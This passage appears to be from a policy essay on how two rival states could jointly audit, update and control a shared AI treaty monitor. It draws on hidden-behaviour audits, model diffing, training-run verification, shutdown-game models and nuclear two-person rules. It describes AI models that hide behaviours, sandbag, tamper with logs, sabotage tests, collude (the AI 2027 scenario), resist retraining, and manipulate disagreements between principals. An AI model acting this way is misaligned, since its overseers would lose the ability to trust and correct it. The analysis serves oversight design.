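Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AuditBench* with 56 models. Most were easy to use for ordinary tasks, but each had one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to admit. One behaviour was a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what A and B would fear. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, audited the models. After questioning a model at length, the agent made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. They ran each audit 16 times.

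The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation. The most effective extra tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest class and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest class, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

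A rough calculation shows how large a penalty a treaty would need at such detection rates. Let d be the chance that B catches a disloyal update, G what A gains if it gets through, and L what A loses if B catches it. Trying is worthwhile for A if (1 − d)G is greater than dL. At a detection rate of 58%, a loss of about three quarters of the gain is enough to deter A. At 22.2%, the loss must be about three and a half times the gain. A veto backed by weak audits therefore depends on severe penalties, which rivals may find hard to impose on each other.

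A treaty monitor might do better or worse than these rates. A government would use stronger models than Haiku 4.5, along with human experts, and in an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's planted objective. But the researchers also note that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the agent knew there was something to find. The results therefore do not give a rate of false accusations, which B would need before rejecting an update that A swore was honest. One tool, designed to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have.

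Repeating the audit is of limited help, because sixteen audits produce up to 160 guesses and someone has to find out which, if any, are true. Some behaviours are also much harder to find than others. In ordinary conversation, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and undue deference to users in only 17.

An exercise on deliberate underperformance is closer to what A would want from a corrupted monitor. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors received five models, two of which did worse than they could on certain tasks, and had to identify those models and tasks. The auditors classified one of the five models correctly.

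### Comparing the new version with the old

B has already approved the previous version of the model, so after an update it mainly needs to examine what changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares this approach to the way programmers review changes to software. Programmers can read the altered lines, but retraining can alter billions of numbers at once, none of which has an obvious meaning.

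Ordinary tests are a poor substitute because they measure only what their designers thought to test. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that these tests can miss unexpected changes between one revision of a model and the next. "Model diffing" methods look for differences without specifying them in advance.

The method that Kocher and colleagues propose is simple enough for two governments to run themselves. A language model gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a score called a logit. The method feeds the same ordinary text to both versions and subtracts the old score from the new one:

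Δ(token, text) = new logit − old logit

The method lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position in the text, then finds which tokens appear on those lists most often. Reasonable settings are 1,000 passages, the first 30 positions in each, and 100 tokens per position. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about something else.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model with 52 false beliefs about what AI systems prefer when they grade other models. One was that they prefer recipes containing chocolate. The model had also been trained to conceal these beliefs. The method found tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. This is impressive for a search that started without any suspected beliefs, though it may have missed up to two thirds. But the researchers already had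 the list of beliefs, and an auditor who found "chocolate" without that list would still have to work out what was wrong.

The choice of text also affects what a comparison reveals. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish. A and B should therefore compare versions using real monitoring records from both countries, in both languages, as well as general text. A change that affects only one kind of record might never show up in general text.

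A comparison may find a difference that the update did not cause, because new records can make a model respond differently even when the model has not changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes one way to separate the two causes. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more readable parts called features, and adapt it in three stages: to the old model with the new data, to the new model with the old data, and to the new model with the new data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably came from the update. The method requires the training data and the internals of both models, which are among the things the two states would most want to hide.

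B can do much of this work without the weights. The method of Kocher and colleagues needs only the scores of both versions. Kempf and colleagues found that an improved method in which a language model describes behavioural differences did about as well as one based on internal features. The best tools in the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues did not look inside the model either. A state could therefore let its rival's auditors query both versions at a guarded terminal without handing over the weights. Access to the weights may become more useful as tools for reading a model's internals improve.

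Successors are harder to compare. The scoring method works only if both versions divide text into the same tokens, and a successor may divide it differently. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends comparison to models with different internal designs, but by its own account it is the first to apply its technique this way. The states would therefore have the least mature tools for checking a successor, even though it changes the system more than any other update.

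### Checking the training run itself

The states could avoid some of this investigation by checking how the new weights were produced. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) defines this task precisely. The checker knows the hash of the starting weights, the training data and the settings. It must establish that the final weights came from running the agreed number of training steps on that data, without tampering.

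Repeating the whole run would do this but could be very expensive. *OVIG* (2026) describes a cheaper procedure for companies that hire others to train models. The company doing the training first commits to a record of the run, including intermediate versions of the weights. After that, parts of the run are selected at random and a committee repeats them. If any part differs from the record by more than an agreed margin, the company does not get paid. A and B could put engineers from both countries on the committee, but they would need a penalty other than withholding payment.

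Random checks are much more likely to catch extensive cheating than brief cheating. If each training step has a 1% chance of selection, a state that tampers with 300 steps will escape detection about 5% of the time, compared with about 90% for a state that tampers with only 10. Repeating every step may therefore be worthwhile for a short retraining run.

The committee also needs a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that re-running parts of a training run can verify practically every property of it, from the data to the model's design. But the operator must send its full record of the run to the trusted data centre. Building one would be difficult for A and B, though easier than agreeing on who controls the shared system, because it would only check calculations.

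*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to reduce how much training a checker must repeat. During training, the software produces a linked chain of records, with a compact fingerprint of the weights and a record of the data at every step. It also selects occasional steps for replay. The fingerprints make it hard to change only a few weights without leaving a trace. A checker can then ask whether the trainer used a particular piece of data or left it out. The researchers tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model with about 2 billion, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

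Liu and Sharma designed the method to make scientific claims easier to trust, and it would be harder to rely on under a treaty. The fast version runs a scrambled program beside the training software and assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter that program. An intelligence service with physical access to the machine would have the means and the motive to try. A cryptographic alternative avoids this assumption but is slower. The method also gives its fullest protection only when the checker can see both the model and the training data.

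Even a perfect check of the training run would prove only that the trainer followed the procedure, not what the procedure produces. If A chose records that left out a certain pattern of chip use, the monitor could fail to recognise that pattern even if the trainer was honest. The two states would need to select the data together, verify the run, and then audit the result, because each step covers a gap in the others.

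### A repair that B would rather delay

All this checking takes time, and delay can hurt one state more than the other. Suppose engineers find a security defect that lets B read A's raw records through the shared system. The fix is forty lines of code, but B asks for 60 days to review it. B has a legitimate reason, because the new code handles records on their way from A to the model and could drop incriminating ones. But B also benefits from every week the defect stays open, and A cannot tell which reason matters more to B.

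If A may stop the model alone, it has some bargaining power, but how much depends on the losses a stop causes. Suppose that A loses 3 and B gains 2 in each week of exposure, while both states lose 4 in each week without the monitor. A will put up with the exposure because it would lose more by stopping, and B will gain 2 a week by delaying the repair. If simple meters keep running during a stop, so that each state loses only 2 a week, A will stop the model at once, and B will lose 2 a week until it approves the repair. A fallback that keeps losses small during a stop therefore makes a veto over updates harder to exploit.

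The treaty could also let A install an emergency patch without B's consent for, say, 14 days, provided that A gave B the code immediately. But the patch could blind the monitor long enough to hide several forbidden training runs if the treaty set the lower limit of 10^24 operations. To guard against this, the states could keep the unpatched version running on a sealed, offline machine and feed it the same records. If the patch only closed the leak, both versions should raise the same alarms.

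On day 15, the system should go to its safe state unless both governments have approved the patch or a replacement. If the patch expired and the old version returned instead, B could wait two weeks and regain its access. If the patch stayed until B objected, A would have a unilateral right to update. Under the safe-state rule, B can keep delaying only by giving up the monitor's full reports. A must not be able to restart the 14 days by resubmitting almost the same patch.

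The states could instead approve some kinds of change in advance, such as closing an unnecessary network connection, along with the tests that each repair must pass. Neither would know whose secrets the next defect would expose, so both would have reason to make the rule fair. A could then repair the leak within a day if the repair was of an approved kind.

The states should classify changes by what they can affect, because a one-line change can do more harm than a large one. Small changes can also accumulate. Twenty adjustments that each lowered the estimate of computing by 1% would together lower it by about 18%. The states should therefore compare every new version with the last one they fully audited, as well as with the previous version.

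Either state might also have the right to roll the system back to the last version that both approved. Rollback is easier to accept than a unilateral patch because the other state has already examined the version being restored. It is useful when a recent update has gone wrong, but it does not help if the approved version already contained the defect. It may even restore a vulnerability that a later update had fixed, and a state that had learned to deceive the old version would have a good reason to request a rollback.

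To prevent this, the treaty could let either state remove an old version from the list. A hostile state might remove every version, leaving nothing to run, but it could already get the same result by ordering a stop and refusing a restart. A rollback must restore the old instructions, tools and reference data along with the weights. Otherwise the states would run a combination that neither had tested.

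Jointly run training can fix faults in the weights but is far too slow for an urgent patch. Each state could carry out the same run on its own machines, with the same starting weights, data and settings, and compare the results. If either altered its own copy, the results would differ. But different machines rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so the states would have to tolerate small discrepancies, and someone might hide a change among them. The states would also pay for the training twice and see each other's methods.

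The cooperation that joint checking requires has some precedent. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods of nuclear verification during the Cold War, and consider AI verification a relatively suitable subject for rivals to study together. Rivals can share a method for checking a training run more safely than they can share a better method for training.

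### Consensus-1 and the problem of the untrustworthy adviser

Auditors of large models already depend on other AI models, and governments may come to rely on those models for the final judgment. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, describes how this could go wrong. In one of its two endings, the United States slows down to make its AI safer, and in 2028 the American and Chinese governments both take advice from superhuman AIs. The American AI, Safer-4, is trustworthy, but the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, only pretends to be.

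American diplomats warn China about DeepCent-2 and offer to prove their case if China gives them the model's weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests designed by Safer-4, which China can run in its own data centres. China has its older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security at those data centres, but the conversation gets nowhere.

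The two AIs then secretly agree to divide the resources of space between themselves and design a treaty that hides the bargain. A new AI, Consensus-1, will enforce the treaty on chips that can run nothing else. It will put the treaty ahead of any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells China only about the public treaty. Both governments approve the design, and their inspectors confirm that each side is replacing its chips. Around 2030, China's AI systems help bring down its government.

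In this story, both states fully follow the joint consent procedure. Each has a veto, examines the proposal and approves it, but China is mistaken about what it is approving. Using older models as auditors was a sensible precaution, since they were less able to deceive and perhaps had less reason to. It failed because the AI under suspicion controlled the machines they used. China also received an accurate warning, but it came from a rival with an obvious interest in giving a false one.

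In the scenario's other ending, both governments have untrustworthy AIs, and neither learns Consensus-1's real purpose. In a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American AIs audit each other, but one has tampered with its own logs, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. Chinese experts use their own AI to interpret the published findings, and it steers them towards the wrong conclusion. Three AIs eventually design Consensus-1 together, but even they are not entirely sure they gave it the goals they intended.

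These stories describe systems far more capable than a treaty monitor needs to be, and they are not evidence that governments will behave this way. But they identify a condition that A and B could meet. Each state should run its audits on machines that the audited AI, its successors and its close relatives have never managed. It should also keep some older models offline for these audits and have people check a sample of the results by hand. The two states could also exchange auditors, so that an AI trying to deceive B would have to deceive A's tools as well. This would not help if the two AIs worked together, as they do in the story.

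Even with honest designers, Consensus-1 would have another flaw. Its priorities override retraining, so the governments cannot change them after the first approval. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and, according to Rodriguez and Cox, keep the whole process reversible. A and B could apply the same principle by refusing any update that would prevent them from jointly making another, however well it performs in tests.

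## How the AI should respond when its two principals give opposed orders

The rules on stops and updates protect A and B only if the shared system follows them when the two governments disagree. The system could also influence whether they disagree, because both act on the reports it writes. Most research on making AI systems accept correction assumes that one person or organisation gives the orders, so A and B would have to work out which parts of it still apply when two governments do.

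### Conditions written for one authority

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions an AI must meet to count as corrigible. All four refer to "the programmers" as if they always agreed.

First, the AI must tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. If A tries to alter the shared system while B tries to keep it unchanged, the system can't assist both. Second, it must not manipulate or deceive them. The system could avoid lying to either state, but it would have to keep each state's secrets from the other. If B asks whether A has requested a patch, B may learn something even from a refusal to answer. Third, the AI should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. If A disconnects B's stop switch and calls this maintenance, a system that reconnects the switch has overruled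 A. Fourth, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any new systems it creates. A could order an update that removes B's ability to do so, and the system would fail B by assisting A.

The conditions make sense again if "the programmers" means whoever the treaty authorises to take each step. If updates require joint consent, an update from A alone is not a correction by the system's principals, and the system has no duty to assist it. Corrigibility can therefore make an AI respect a division of rights between A and B, but they have to agree on it first.

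Soares and colleagues also built a small mathematical model in which an AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. The AI chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score. They wanted a scoring rule under which the AI shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job. They knew of no rule that met all these requirements.

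Suppose an AI scores 10 for running normally and 2 for shutting down, and there is a 20% chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. If misleading the programmers lowers the score for running to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 5%, the expected score rises to 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 2 = 8.65, so the AI misleads them. If shutting down scored 20 instead, giving up a point of the running score to raise the chance of a press to 50% would increase the expected score from 12 to 14.5. The AI might even do deliberate harm to make someone press the button. In this simple model, the designers can remove both incentives by giving shutdown the same score as the best normal result.

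The either-state rule treats a press of the shutdown button by A, B or both as a shutdown order, while the both-state rule requires both to press. The model can accommodate either rule, but the choice affects which deceptions are easy. An AI that scores higher by staying on needs to mislead only one government under the both-state rule, but must mislead both under the either-state rule. However, under the either-state rule, an AI that scores higher when it is off needs to alarm only one government.

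*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an AI that prefers what would happen if nobody pressed its shutdown button will try to prevent a press, and an AI that prefers shutdown will try to cause one. One assumption is that the AI cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad doubts that arguments of this kind show as much as people think. His dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks. An AI might likewise prefer to continue and still stop on request. If two states gave such an AI opposite orders, it would need to know whose request counts. Some current models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to predict what future systems would do when a catastrophe was at stake.

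### What a stop order tells the AI

An AI might also accept an order to stop because the order gives it useful information. "The Off-Switch Game", a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, develops this idea. In the game, an AI that aims only to benefit one human doesn't know whether an action it is considering would help or harm that person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

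Suppose the action is worth +8 to the human with probability 3/4 and −8 with probability 1/4. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits for the human to decide, a rational human will allow the action only if it is helpful, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 8 = 6. The AI therefore does best by waiting, even without a separate rule about obedience. With a rational human, waiting is never worth less than acting at once or switching off.

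Real people make mistakes, and Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how much this matters. Suppose the AI's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratically the human chooses. The AI prefers to wait, or is indifferent, only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

When σ and β both equal 1, the AI acts without permission if it expects a benefit above 0.5. It defers less as it becomes more certain or comes to see the human as less reliable.

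The game also assumes that all the gains and losses the AI counts fall to the human with the switch. This assumption fails when the switch belongs to one of two rivals. Suppose A asks the shared system to run an intensive scan of some data centres in B. The scan usually reassures A and takes up little of B's computing time, but on fragile machines A learns little and the scan badly disrupts B's other work. B knows whether its machines are fragile, but neither A nor the system does.

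| Machines in B | Probability | Effect on A | Effect on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3/4 | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| Fragile | 1/4 | +1 | −9 | −8 |

The totals are the same as in the game with one human. But B loses in both cases, so it orders a stop in both, and the system can't use the order to tell them apart. The system still expects a total of 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = +4. If it maximises the total, it will ignore B and run the scan.

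Asking B how much it would lose wouldn't help, because B would always claim 9. A could also get its way more often by exaggerating its gains. Even if the system judged the joint benefit perfectly, B could stop it only when the system already agreed that stopping was best for the pair, so B would have no real right to stop it. The system's deference must therefore not depend on its estimate of joint benefit.

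If the AI always obeys B, the two states lose a worthwhile scan in three cases out of four. They can recover it by bargaining. If A offers B a payment of 5 to allow the scan, B accepts when the machines are ordinary, because it loses only 2, and refuses when they are fragile, because it would lose 9. The scan then goes ahead only when the total is positive, and the expected total rises to 6, as in the original game. B's answer now reveals whether the machines are fragile, because B gives up the payment by refusing.

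An offer of 5 works even if each state counts half of the other's gains as its own losses. Instead of money, A could offer to allow a similar scan on its own territory. In either case, the governments weigh the benefits and the system obeys B's decision.

### Designs that do not weigh the benefits

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an AI that defers no matter how much its task is worth. The AI scores its conduct on five criteria, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding actions that close off future options, and doing the task. Waiting scores +1 on the first criterion, while acting without approval or switching itself off scores −1.

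The weights on the five counts keep the task from outweighing the rest. If task results range from −10 to +10, for example, the weights 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions in their easiest case. Acting without approval then lowers the score by 86 points, while the best task result beats the worst by only 20. An expected joint gain of 4 could not lead such a system to run the scan against B's order if the treaty required B's approval.

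For a single decision with one human overseer, Nayebi proves that the best policy under this scheme always waits, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. For a series of decisions, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance of a violation, which depends on how accurately the AI has learned the five scores and how well it plans. Let γ be the weight the AI gives to the next round relative to the present one. Nayebi requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that is more than four times the fourth weight, but one of those margins is smaller than the fourth weight. The conditions can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, and the limit then grows more than ninefold with each extra round. A treaty monitor that makes decisions for years would need almost perfect training for the limit to be useful.

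Nayebi also proves that neither obedience nor benefit implies the other, so an AI may accept every correction and still do its overseer more harm than good. To show that this design benefits the overseer, Nayebi assumes the overseer stops the AI whenever stopping has the better expected result. B would instead stop the system whenever stopping was better for B. The proof of benefit would therefore not apply to a treaty that specified whose approval the system must await, although the proof of deference could.

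*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) changes almost any goal so that the AI loses nothing by accepting an update. Imagine an AI crossing a grid to reach a target. It must pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but it can prevent the request by making a detour to press a button. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the AI refuses the request and 6 on average if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9. If the designers forbid refusal, the AI takes the detour.

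Hudson's method gives the AI the option of refusing without penalty, then rewards each route as though the AI had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. If the bonus is 0.1, the direct route earns 10.1 with acceptance and 10 with refusal, while the detour earns at most 9.1. The AI therefore takes the direct route and accepts the request. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses, so it gains nothing by interfering with what happens afterwards. Hudson claims that the method meets four of the five requirements in the model of Soares and colleagues, and adds an extension to cover successors.

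The method applies only to updates that arrive through "designated channels". In one grid test, the AI could meet authorised and unauthorised shutdown signals and was meant to disable only the unauthorised ones. An AI with the transformed goal did this at a high rate, whereas the other versions almost never did. The result is encouraging for a system with one owner, but it also points to a risk for a shared one. If B's line were missing from the list of channels, a system working exactly as intended might cut it. Hudson accepts that people must choose carefully which channels to designate, who may use them and which updates they may send.

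The bonus gives the AI a reason to accept authorised updates, but no reason to prefer one to another that contradicts it. The method also discourages the AI from blocking an update only if it would have to give something up to do so. In a shared system, it might have many ways to block one without giving anything up, such as delivering B's message before A's. Hudson's proof that the change does not reduce performance assumes that an action has the same results whatever goal the AI has. That may not hold when governments are involved, because B would probably react differently to the same report if it knew that A had just changed the system's goal.

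### Several AIs under one overseer

A and B might build their shared system from several AIs, perhaps with one in each country. Agrawal and colleagues study several AIs that answer to one human, rather than one AI that answers to two governments. Their work is still relevant because AIs that each defer when alone may stop deferring when they work together.

In one example, two AIs each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and gets 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each AI expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to be worth −0.48. If the other campaign is off, each AI waits for the manager, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching without permission is worth 0.48.

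Waiting becomes riskier for an AI if the other might launch, because the manager sometimes makes mistakes and could leave only the other AI's campaign running. When the second AI launches, the expected value for the first is −0.10 if it launches and −0.18 if it waits. The second has a similar reason not to wait, and the only stable outcome is that both launch without permission.

The AIs remain deferential when the effects of their actions simply add up, but even small interactions between those effects can end their deference. The parts of a treaty monitor would probably interact in this way, since a reading from one country is worth more when the monitor can compare it with a reading from the other. The two states should therefore test how the whole system responds to an order to stop, even if every part has passed its own test. Agrawal and colleagues leave the case of several human principals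 to future work and expect it to be harder.

### Four responses to a conflict

A treaty could require the system to respond to opposed orders in one of several ways. One is to enter the safe state, in which the AI model is off but the meters keep recording.

| Design | A orders a stop, B objects | A orders an update, B objects | Both order something the treaty forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey either state's stop, but only joint changes | Stops | Keeps the current version | Obeys |
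| Go to the safe state on any conflict | Safe state | Safe state | Obeys |
| Put the treaty's text above either state | Applies the text's stopping rule | Applies the text's updating rule | Refuses until they amend the treaty |
| Treat the pair as one principal | Does what it judges the pair to want | Does what it judges the pair to want | Obeys |

If the AI stops when either state orders it to and accepts only changes that both approve, each government gets the protection it needs most, and the AI does not have to decide who is right. But if training has given the AI a reason to keep its current goals, it could gain by provoking disagreement over updates, because one state's refusal is enough to preserve those goals. If state A is 90% likely to approve a patch, a warning that lowers state B's probability of approving it from 90% to 30% cuts the chance of joint approval from 81% to 27%, and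 the warning could be entirely true. The states should therefore keep the AI out of discussions about its own updates and rely on engineers and separate tools for advice.

Either government could exploit a rule that sends the AI to the safe state on any conflict, even though such a rule looks more cautious. If A wants the monitor off, it can request a patch that B is certain to refuse and then blame B for the stop. The AI may also gain by timing or hiding disagreements. If it scores higher by staying on, it could hold back A's order until B's deadline for objecting has passed. If its designers have made the safe state too rewarding, it could provoke a disagreement to trigger it. A separate device should record and deliver the orders, so that the AI cannot choose when each government learns of them. The AI should also go to the safe state only for conflicts over what the system is doing now.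 A disagreement over a future update can wait while the approved version keeps running.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes AI agents that obey their own state unless an order would breach a designated treaty. Each state would deploy its own agents, but A and B could apply the same principle to a shared AI, placing the treaty above both governments. Before acting, the AI would look for provisions that an order might breach, consider the possible readings, consult rulings where the text was unclear, and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if that chance exceeded a level of risk that the states had accepted in advance. Since an AI can consult very long documents, the states could write detailed rules for individual data centres and settle many conflicts before they arose.

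Some provisions would still have two defensible readings, one of which favoured A. *Treaty-Following AI* says governments are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their own state's interests in such cases. A shared system has no single state to favour, so A and B would have to ask for the most impartial reading and then agree on what that was. They might also be reading different texts, because the Chinese and English versions of a treaty can have equal authority but differ slightly in meaning.

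Anyone interpreting a treaty under international law must also consider how the parties have applied it since signing it. If the system searched for this evidence itself, a government could change the system's behaviour by planting documents. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a pro-Russian network that produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A and B could limit their system to a joint archive and treat every addition as an update that both must approve.

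An AI that follows a text gains little from disagreement itself, but it gains influence whenever the text is unclear. Its written reasoning may not reveal how it reached its answer. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, AI models described the correct method for identifying a rule of international law but did not use it to reach their conclusions. Deeks and Hollis therefore favour leaving final authority over interpretation with independent human experts. A and B would also need a rule for the weeks when the experts are deliberating. The simplest is that an order to stop the AI takes effect at once, while an order to update it waits for the experts' decision.

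Several people can be treated as one principal in a company because its directors have a procedure for turning their votes into a single decision. If A and B adopted such a procedure and the system obeyed only its results, the system would carry on during every deadlock, which is equivalent to the both-state rule. If the system instead tried to infer what the pair wanted, it would be estimating joint benefit again. Agrawal and colleagues note that a single human can stand for several principals if those principals share the same interests and can coordinate, but rival states can't be relied on to do either. An AI that scored higher when the pair agreed could also raise its score by preventing disagreements, which a treaty monitor could do most easily by leaving violations out of its reports.

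The most workable arrangement would combine several of these designs. The system would obey an authorised stop from either state but accept only updates that both approve. The text would define what counts as a valid order, and people would settle disputes about its meaning. The system would disregard the pair's supposed wishes and their combined benefit when deciding whether to obey.

### Deciding who speaks for a state

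AI companies already publish rules for resolving conflicting instructions, mainly by ranking the people who give them. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank the company's own rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when principals disagree about safety.

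A and B can't rank themselves this way unless one accepts a junior position. OpenAI's rule for equals would be worse, because each government could cancel the other's order by sending a new one, and the AI would follow whichever order came last.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation. Even then, it should not deceive anyone, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. This is a useful model for a shared system, which could stop working for an authority whose legitimacy is in doubt without acting against it. But a state would hesitate to accept this rule if its rival could trigger it with a false report of theft.

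A coup would be harder to handle than a forged message. Suppose generals seize A's capital while the elected president escapes abroad, and both send orders with valid credentials. The credentials show that each sender has the right keys, but not which one lawfully governs A. If the system decided between them, it would be choosing A's government for the purposes of the treaty, and it might favour the claimant less likely to shut it down. If B decided, it could recognise whichever side offered better terms, or suspend A's rights by recognising neither.

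The treaty could instead set a default for disputed authority. Either claimant could stop the AI model, but neither could approve an update or a restart. If nobody ordered a stop, the approved version would keep running, which would be valuable to B when B had most reason to worry about events in A. Updates need the stricter rule because the harm from a bad one lasts longer. A's full rights would return once a body named in the treaty had accepted new credentials. Both states would have to choose that body before either knew whose government might fall.

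Stolen credentials are another reason to treat stops and updates differently. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that attackers could deceive an AI with fake interfaces, identities or certificates. If B stole A's keys, it could forge A's consent and pass off a secret update as a joint one. The system should therefore hold each update for a fixed period while officials from both states confirm it through a separate channel. It could still obey a stop immediately.

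If someone steals the weights or tampers with the running system, the AI's rules offer little protection, since whoever controls a copy can retrain it to ignore them. The two states also cannot count on a test to show that a suspect copy still follows the rules. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI, after a hack, will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one could build an AI that violates corrigibility if and only if that program eventually finishes running. A procedure that judged every such AI correctly could therefore tell whether any program would ever finish, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

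Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi shows that one party could prove the result to another without revealing the weights. But a copy that passes a check of a thousand steps could still misbehave on the next one. After a suspected hack, A and B should therefore close the route the attacker used, then erase the suspect copy from their machines and reinstall the last version both approved.

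## The two-person rule and nuclear dual keys between allies

After a suspected hack, A and B would each want to be sure that the other could install only the version both had approved. A lock that needs both of them to open it might give them that assurance, which a treaty clause can't. Nuclear forces have decades of experience with such locks. The two-person rule is a safeguard within one government that stops a lone individual from tampering with a nuclear weapon or firing it. A dual key is an agreement between two governments that lets either one prevent a weapon's use. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve two people turning two keys.

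### Two people under one command

The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear safety, sets out the American version of the two-person rule. The rule is meant to minimise a lone person's chances of doing anything incorrect or unauthorised to a weapon, and to expose any attempt. Nobody may do the work alone. Each team member must have passed a reliability screening and completed the training, must know the task's safety requirements, and must be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Any member may halt the work, and all members must take immediate steps to stop such an act.

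Staff must report a violation whenever a person alone in a restricted area could have tampered with a weapon, even if there is no sign of damage. A and B could adopt the same standard for the machines that run their shared system, because someone left alone with them might copy the weights without leaving a trace.

The requirement to recognise an incorrect act is much harder to meet with software. A second technician can see when the first disconnects the wrong cable on a missile, but if A's engineer loads a corrupted model, B's engineer sees only someone copying a file. B's engineer can check that the file's hash matches the approved one, but has to rely on earlier audits to know whether the file deserved approval, and those audits may have missed hidden behaviour.

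The Air Force lets foreign nationals join a two-person team at allied bases if the host country puts them through an equivalent reliability programme. State A would be unlikely to trust state B's assurance that B's engineers are reliable. But it could accept a team with one engineer from each state, because such a team relies on each engineer watching the other and can work even if one is hostile.

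The two-person rule may work better when the two people are suspicious of each other. *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in 2013 missile crews at two American bases deliberately left the blast door of their launch centre open while one of the two officers slept. The safety rules allow one officer to sleep only if the door is secured. Colleagues who share long shifts may agree to ignore an inconvenient rule, and the second person is then no longer a safeguard. Engineers from rival states would have less reason to cover for each other, though more reason to make false accusations.

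### From the President's order to a launch

Two officers at a time stand watch in each underground launch control centre for Minuteman missiles, the land-based part of the American nuclear force. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure at Delta One, a former centre in South Dakota that is now part of a historic site.

1. The President, who alone can authorise a launch, gives the order. An alarm sounds at Delta One and a coded message comes over the speakers.
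2. Both officers check that the message is authentic.
3. They open a small red safe that holds two launch keys. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one.
4. Each officer inserts a key into a separate console. The commander reads out the codes and the deputy verifies and repeats them.
5. They turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
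6. Another launch centre or an airborne command post adds its own command, and the missiles launch.

*The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese from an Air Force public affairs office, describes a similar scheme for today's Minuteman III. A code first enables the missile, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol. The crew then turns a key and three launch switches at the same time, which sends a single "launch vote" to the missile. A launch takes two votes, each from a separate crew. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both members of a crew to authenticate the order before they begin to enable or launch a missile.

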